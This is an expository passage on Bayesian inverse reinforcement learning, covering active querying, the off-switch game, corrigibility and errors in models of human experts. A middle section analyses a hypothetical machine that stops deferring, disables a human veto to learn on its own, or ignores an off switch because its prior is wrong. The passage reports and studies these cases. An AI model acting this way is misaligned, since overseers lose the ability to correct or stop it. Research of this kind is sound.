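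Their rule, PAC-EIG, compares the apprentice's action in each state with every alternative and puts the regret into one of three classes: zero, below ε(1 − γ), or at least that much. It then selects the starting state s₀ with the highest

I(τ; E | s₀, D)

where τ is the trajectory that the expert would produce from s₀, D is the record so far and E is the full list of regret classes. The windscreen scores zero under this rule, because the apprentice's regret there is already known.

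As long as no policy meets the PAC standard, there must be a state where the apprentice's action may be the best one but may also be much worse than some alternative. The expert would choose differently in the two cases, so an answer there carries at least a certain minimum of information. The initial uncertainty about E is finite, and dividing it by this minimum gives an upper bound on the expected number of questions:

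4 log 3 · |A|³(|A| − 1)⁴|S|² / [δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²]

where |S| is the number of states. Bajgar and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for an expert who makes mistakes. As a forecast it is useless. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 trillion questions. In their test on random 10 × 10 grids with β = 4, the learner met the same standard within 50. The guarantee also uses the learner's own posterior probabilities, so it holds only if the prior and the model of the expert are right.

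That test had only two possible starting states, which meant much of the grid hardly mattered. The successful rule was a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the apprentice would visit it. The unweighted version did no better than Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR. On 8 × 8 grids where the apprentice could start anywhere, Reward-EIG, ActiveVaR and the regret-based rule performed about equally well. The choice between learning the reward and improving the policy therefore seems to matter most when the apprentice will never visit large parts of the environment.

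### Queries from an approximate posterior

These tests used small grids, where exact sampling is feasible. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested whether QVIRL's approximate posterior is good enough for choosing questions. On random grids, each method used Reward-EIG to choose up to 30 starting states and received a five-step expert trajectory from each. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, the MCMC reference, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 queries. This fits with how little AVRIL's variances respond to the expert's choices. AVRIL also has no distribution over Q*, so the researchers had to sample its rewards and solve the Bellman equation for each sample.

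In Lunar Lander, QVIRL started from one expert trajectory, chose among 100 candidate states and received a ten-step demonstration from each state it picked. Averaged over 10 runs, both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR did substantially better than random queries. But random choice is a weak baseline, and all the candidates came from the expert's flights, so the learner could not ask about situations the expert had avoided. In a longer test, the learner might also repeat questions the expert has already settled, because QVIRL tends to stay unsure after seeing the same choice many times.

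### The off-switch game

A learner asks questions because the answers improve its decisions. Russell argues that a machine that is unsure what people want should let them stop it for the same reason. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes three principles for beneficial AI: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues call Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning a possible way to put these principles into practice, where the prior represents the initial uncertainty and the demonstrations are the behaviour.

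Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, with Russell as a co-author, turned the argument into a model. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The robot should wait because

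E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is at least as large because max(U, 0) is never less than either U or 0. It is strictly larger whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The same kind of inequality made averaging value functions a mistake for the robot that fetched drinks, but here the human, who knows the preference, makes the choice.

Suppose the apprentice plans to keep worn buses on the road, but the manager can veto the plan and have them sent in as before. The plan is worth 1.1 if the manager is easygoing and −4.7 if the manager is cautious.

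| Probability of a cautious manager | Act without asking | Wait, manager never errs | Wait, manager has β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.22 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.82 |

With a manager who never errs, waiting is always best. With β = 1, an easygoing manager vetoes this good plan 25% of the time, and the apprentice does better acting alone once the probability of a cautious manager falls below about 5.6%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of U should wait only if the human is perfectly rational. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, likewise find that when the human has limited rationality, a machine leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain what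 the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's decision depends on only five statistics.

If the robot's belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from waiting over its next best option is

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is its slope, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty raises the first term. But a designer can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. So an overconfident method such as AVRIL would make a machine defer too little, and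 an underconfident one would make it less useful.

### When a machine stops deferring

The model includes no penalty for asking. When the probability that the manager is cautious is 1%, waiting for a manager who never errs gains only 0.05, so any penalty above 0.05 for interrupting them would make it better to act. ActiveVaR's stopping rule deliberately has the same effect, because the learner stops asking once the estimated risk is small enough.

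The model also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a machine has code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows which version the code suits. Code for 1.0 gains 3 on 1.0 and loses 1 on 2.0. Code for 2.0 gains 5 on 2.0 but crashes 1.0, losing 5. If all four combinations are equally likely and the machine always asks, the user's best reply is to allow the code only on 2.0, for an average of 1. If the machine runs code for 1.0 without asking and checks only before running code for 2.0, the average is 1.75. The best plan for both therefore involves less deference, even though the user is perfectly rational. Giving the user more information can reduce deference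 further.

Another objection, made in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, is that a machine can learn about people by watching them, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as a reply from MIRI, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's group at Berkeley. In the bus example, the uncertainty can shrink quickly. If the manager leaves one worn bus on the road for a month, the probability that the manager is cautious falls from 10% to about 1.3%, and the apprentice stops waiting for approval.

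A machine that foresees this may resist even earlier. With a 10% chance of a cautious manager and β = 1, submitting the plan for approval is worth 0.74. The machine could instead disable the veto, watch the manager until little doubt remains, and then decide, which would be worth up to 0.99 minus any losses in the meantime. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves out this option, because the robot can learn only from the human's decision about the switch.

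The apprentice can reasonably stop asking if its posterior has settled on the truth, because it then knows what the manager wants and the manager's slips would only get in the way. But the posterior can settle on the truth only if the prior included it. An apprentice that assumed the manager's reward was the bus company's revenue would give the cautious manager a probability of zero, and would attribute every veto to the 25% of cases in which an easygoing manager slips. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) similarly questions whether a machine is certain to learn our actual preferences, and adds that it may not value learning at all.

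Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, calculates how much harm such an error could do. A safe action is worth 1 to a human, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake makes the machine use 2 + 52θ instead. The risky action then looks better for both values of θ, so no instruction from the human can change the machine's choice. The human loses 50 in 5% of cases, and even with the best possible instructions the expected result is −1.05. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine can choose whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can achieve an expected result of 0.9. Hard-coded obedience requires only one small piece of code to work, whereas deference based on uncertainty requires the entire prior and reward model to be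 right. But the hard-coded switch also fails if the machine can reach its goal by a route on which the switch isn't available.

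## When the assumed model of the expert is wrong

Carey's machine failed because its prior excluded what the human wanted. Even when the prior includes the right answer, the posterior can concentrate on a wrong one if the observer is wrong about how the expert's values lead to choices.

### Growing surer of the wrong value

In the earlier example of an expert who chooses between left and right, the probit model with σ = 1 gives the better state a probability of Φ(D/√2), where D is the difference in value. An observer who sees the expert pick it 95% of the time infers that D = √2 × 1.645 = 2.33. Now suppose the expert has the same values but has to hurry, and picks the better state only 55% of the time. An observer who keeps σ at 1 infers that D = √2 × 0.126 = 0.18.

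A longer record makes this worse. On average, each hurried choice about doubles the odds in favour of 0.18 over 2.33, so after 20 choices the odds are around a million to one. After 1,000 choices, the 90% interval for D runs from 0.09 to 0.27.

In general, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the reward functions that minimise

Σₛ w(s) Σₐ π(a|s) log[π(a|s)/P(a|s, R)]

where π is the expert's real policy and w(s) is the share of recorded decisions that occur in state s. This is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between what the expert does and what the model predicts. If the model is right, the divergence is zero at the true reward. If the model is wrong, the posterior still narrows around the best available fit. Its width depends on the amount of data, not on how far that fit is from the truth.

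The observer of the hurried expert still ranks the two states correctly, so an apprentice who only has to choose between them loses nothing. But suppose that a penalty of 1 is added for going right. The expert would accept this penalty for an improvement of 2.33, while the apprentice, who thinks the improvement is worth 0.18, goes left and loses 1.33 each time. The Tetris games played under a time limit may have involved an error of this kind.

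### Can an observer infer the irrationality too?

One response is to infer how the expert errs as well as what the expert values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They also argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function can fit any policy π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. This ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the whole policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Observing the person in many environments can resolve the ambiguity in a perfect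 expert's rewards, but it may not resolve this one.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair, and they construct three very simple pairs. For the bus manager who runs good engines and sends in worn ones, they would be:

1. The manager wants nothing, and the planner outputs this policy whatever the reward.
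2. The manager gets a reward of 1 for each action that the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. The manager gets −1 for each action that the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of the three pairs above needs a program at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits. A few lines added to that shortest program apply its planner to its reward, which gives the policy, and a few more turn the policy into one of the three pairs.

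The same reasoning applies to opposite rewards. If a planner and reward fit the expert's behaviour, negating the reward and adding a line to the planner that negates it back gives the same policy. So simplicity can't distinguish a manager who wants to avoid breakdowns and acts accordingly from one who wants breakdowns but consistently acts in ways that prevent them.

The last step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than these three pairs. They support it with examples. A sensible account would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as irrational, and one person's judgement varies between occasions, so the policy doesn't seem to determine what is irrational.

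One weak point in the argument is that program length depends on the programming language. If a language had the sensible account built in as a single command, that account would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what a reasonable language is. Another is that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions weren't learned from observation.

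The Boltzmann and probit models are assumptions of this kind, and a Bayesian observer always needs one. The likelihood of a policy is Σₚ P(π|R, p)P(p), which can't be calculated until someone chooses a prior over planners. The argument therefore leaves Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning possible, but part of the model of the expert has to come from somewhere other than the expert's behaviour. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn a demonstrator's biases from similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022).

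### Which errors do no harm

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so an observer needs to know which errors it can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has unlimited data and finds a reward for which its model reproduces the expert's choice probabilities exactly. They ask when this reward is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and when it is guaranteed to rank all policies in the same order, which is a stricter requirement.

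| Assumed model | Same optimal policies if | Same ranking of all policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | the expert takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple condition | only the weight on entropy is wrong |
| Perfect optimality | the model has no error | never |

The Boltzmann model would still meet the first standard if haste lowered an expert's success rate to 55%, but not to 45%. The second standard is much stricter, because if haste affects some states more than others, no single β describes the expert, and the inferred reward can give the wrong trade-offs.

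Errors about the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that if shaping the reward doesn't change a model's predictions, the model can't tolerate a wrong discount factor under either standard, except in environments where actions have no effect. A similar theorem covers transition probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that no policy derived from Q* tolerates wrong transition probabilities, so the probit model has this weakness too.

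The easygoing bus manager's rewards are 13, 3 and 0. Suppose the observer knows that β = 1 but assumes that γ is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. Rewards of 8.6, 3.9 and 0 then explain the manager's choice probabilities exactly, so the observer can't detect the mistake from the fit. But under the true γ, these rewards make it better to keep a worn bus on the road (7.8) than to send it in (7.4), the opposite of what the manager prefers.

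Skalse and Abate point out that their standards are all-or-nothing, and that a small error in γ would presumably change the optimal policy only a little. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measure the size of the errors instead, and conclude that a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

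An observer can also be wrong about which options the expert had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits and takes the flashier one. A robot that doesn't know this concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot thinks the person chose what is actually the worst possible option under the true reward, and so becomes confident of the opposite reward.

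### The worst case and ordinary cases

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They measure error in the choice model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the expert's real policy and the assumed one, and they look for the single most likely reward rather than a posterior.

Their first theorem shows that, for any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any record, there is a possible expert who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. To construct this expert, they make a tiny interval of actions around each recorded action far more attractive, but only under certain rewards. The intervals are too narrow to change the expert's overall behaviour much, but they make the record strong evidence for those rewards.

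Real people are unlikely to have biases at exactly the recorded points. The second theorem excludes such cases by requiring the log-likelihood of every choice to curve downwards, as a function of the reward parameters, by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error of the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

so improving the model lowers the bound in proportion.

The bound is less helpful for reliable experts, because the log-likelihood of a correct choice flattens out as the gap in value grows. In the two-state probit example, 2/c is about 21 if D can range from −2.33 to 2.33. For the hurried expert, the bound on the squared error is then about 14, while the actual squared error is 4.6. If D can be as large as 5, 2/c rises to almost 1,500.

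Hong and colleagues simulated experts who were short-sighted or had false beliefs about how often they would slip. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the assumed model of the expert and the true one. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, where the unknown reward was the position of the landing pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to copy these flights and treated it as the true expert. As they changed the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal pilot to this copy, the reward error fell.

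This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the model by mixing in the right answer, and they had only one number to infer. The test suggests that a better model of people would give better inferred rewards, but it doesn't show how to find such a model.

### When irrationality makes inference easier

An observer who knows how an expert errs can learn more from that expert than from a perfect one. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated biases by changing parts of the Bellman equation. For example, a lower γ makes the expert short-sighted, and raising the transition probabilities to a power and then rescaling them makes the expert overestimate their control over events. They then computed exact posteriors over 64 reward functions in small random MDPs. With 30 recorded steps, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one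 setting that was more informative than perfect rationality.

A driving experiment shows why. Each driver had one of four possible rewards, so an observer needed two bits of information to identify it. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four rewards, so they revealed almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead revealed about one bit, because those who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake.

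These biases can badly mislead a learner that doesn't model them correctly. When Chan and colleagues assumed that a biased expert was a Boltzmann expert with β = 10, the posterior could be worse than the prior, in which case the learner would have done better to ignore the expert. In one grid, a short-sighted expert went to a small reward nearby because a larger one was too far away to notice. A learner using the Boltzmann model concluded that the nearby reward couldn't be much smaller than the distant one.

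The model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed a Boltzmann expert. But the researchers simulated the experts in these tests and chose a single bias for each. Someone observing a real person has to find out which type of bias to assume.

### Inferring the noise as well

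The simplest addition to the model treats β as unknown. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) give β its own prior and use an MCMC sampler that proposes a reward function and a β together. In random MDPs and mazes, the policies they planned from the inferred rewards were better than the demonstrator's own, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. They were also better than PolicyWalk's, but Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis ran PolicyWalk with the shortened likelihood that omits the normalising term, which may account for some of the difference. All the demonstrators followed the Boltzmann model, so the tests don't show how well the method works when a demonstrator doesn't fit that model for any β.

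*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that taking β into account also helps with other kinds of biased and noisy behaviour. But joint inference can't recover information that the choices don't contain. A success rate of 55% fits D = 0.18 with σ = 1 exactly as well as D = 2.33 with σ = 13. The posterior now includes the truth, but only the prior makes one explanation more probable than the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same point about β, which an observer can identify only by using a task whose reward is already known.

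Another option is to record the expert both with and without time pressure. If the expert's values are the same in both conditions and σ is 1 without pressure, the unhurried choices give D = 2.33, and with that D the hurried choices give σ = 13. The observer must know which choices the expert hurried and have the right σ for one of the two conditions.

An expert who is still learning makes smaller errors over time, which the Boltzmann model doesn't describe. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes that the agent makes Boltzmann choices based on its current estimate of the reward, and that the total error of these estimates over T steps grows no faster than T^α, with α below 1. If α = ½, making the record 100 times longer lowers the bound on the average error by a factor of 10.

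### Inferring what the expert believes

Suppose the bus manager sends a worn bus to the understaffed garage. If the manager knows about the shortage, a cautious manager is 3.6 times as likely to make this decision as an easygoing one. But an easygoing manager who hasn't heard that the mechanics left would send the bus in with probability 0.73. A cautious manager who knows they left would do so with probability 0.91, which is only 1.25 times as likely. An observer who wrongly assumes that the manager knows about the shortage will mistake the manager's ignorance of it for caution.

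Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore infer the reward together with the transition probabilities P̂ that the expert believes in. Their prior is

P(R, P̂) ∝ exp(λ Σ log P̂(s′|s, a))

where the sum runs over the recorded transitions. A large λ means that the expert probably has accurate beliefs. Without such a prior, as Wei and colleagues explain, nobody could tell an expert who expects a high reward from one who is too optimistic about reaching it.

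In tests on simulated robots, Wei and colleagues' algorithms beat leading methods that learn from recorded data alone. When λ is large, the inferred transition probabilities are pessimistic about situations outside the record, so the learner avoids relying on guesses there. This helps with imitation but doesn't show that the method can discover false beliefs. Using a large λ means assuming that the expert is nearly right about every recorded transition, which makes the method least suitable for someone like the uninformed manager. Wei and colleagues also compute a single best estimate, though they note that approximating the full posterior would be feasible.

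### Testing the model against the record

An observer can use a posterior predictive check to test whether a fitted model produces behaviour like the expert's. The observer draws many samples from the posterior, simulates a complete new record from each, and compares the simulated records with the real one. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) used 2,000 samples to check three summary statistics, including how often players switched between options. A statistic passed if more than 97.5% of the simulated averages were within 0.05 of the observed average.

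The result depends on which statistics one checks. If an expert makes half of their choices slowly and half in a hurry, the overall success rate is 75%, and an observer who keeps σ at 1 infers D = 0.95. The simulated records also have a success rate of about 75%, so the model passes this check. Checking the two halves separately reveals the error, because the model predicts 75% for both, while the real rates are 95% and 55%.

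If the expert hurries every choice, no such check can reveal the error, because the wrong model, with D = 0.18 and σ = 1, predicts the choices perfectly. The strange pairs of planner and reward that Armstrong and Mindermann constructed would also pass every check, since they all produce the observed policy.

A task with a known reward is a stronger test. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if the Boltzmann model can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from their behaviour either. An observer who knew that D was 2.33 would see that a success rate of 55% is incompatible with σ = 1. The paper's own model, which allows for systematic mistakes, predicted human behaviour better than the Boltzmann model. Such a test still assumes that people adopt the reward they are given and make the same kinds of mistakes in other tasks.

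### How well the models fit people

Researchers have had some success with simple movement tasks, in which each trial is a single decision. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a person sees a target imprecisely, combines this view with prior beliefs about where targets tend to be, chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost, and carries it out imprecisely. The observer infers the person's perceptual noise, prior beliefs, movement noise and costs from the responses.

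Straub and colleagues first train a neural network to output the best movement for any combination of these quantities, so that they don't have to solve the person's decision problem again for every candidate. This is called amortisation, because one long computation saves time on every later use. Training takes ten minutes, and drawing 20,000 posterior samples for a typical set of 60 trials then takes ten seconds. On simulated data, the posteriors closely matched the exact ones wherever an exact solution existed.

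They then fitted the model to data from three experiments with people. The inferred costs explained familiar patterns, such as falling short of a target and giving responses too close to the average. But the researchers also found that beliefs and costs can be hard to separate. Someone who keeps falling short may dislike the effort or may expect targets to be nearer than they are.

Longer sequences of decisions are harder to model. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. They used an adversarial method, which trains a reward and a policy against a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's actions from people's. It returns one reward rather than a posterior. The standard version assumes that people plan over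 an unlimited future, while the new version combines several policies with limited foresight (2 to 10 steps in the road-crossing task) and weights them according to the situation. The table shows how well each method predicted people's actions in new episodes.

| | Crossing, correct action | Crossing, log-likelihood | Highway, correct action | Highway, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 54.9% | −15.67 | 62.9% | −4.42 |
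| Limited, varying foresight | 64.7% | −1.58 | 71.8% | −1.51 |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | −0.95 | 79.4% | −0.62 |

More realistic foresight helps, but the predictions are still poor. A uniform guess over the five actions would have a log-likelihood of −1.61, barely worse than the new method and far better than the standard one. Behavioural cloning predicts best in both tasks. It has an advantage because it is trained to predict actions, and the new episodes came from the same tasks, where copying works well. Even so, its lead means that people's behaviour contains regularities that the planning model misses.

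The inferred rewards changed less than the predictions did. The rewards from the standard and new methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for the highway, similar to the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. The inferred reward may not depend much on assumptions about foresight, or both methods may share other errors. It's impossible to tell which from these data, because nobody knows exactly what the participants valued.

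Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaires. Foresight varied less in more anxious participants (a correlation of −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for the task score. On the highway, more impulsive participants changed their foresight more when another car was close ahead. The measure of this change agreed only weakly between training runs on the same data (0.17 to 0.28), so it is too unstable to reveal much about any individual driver.
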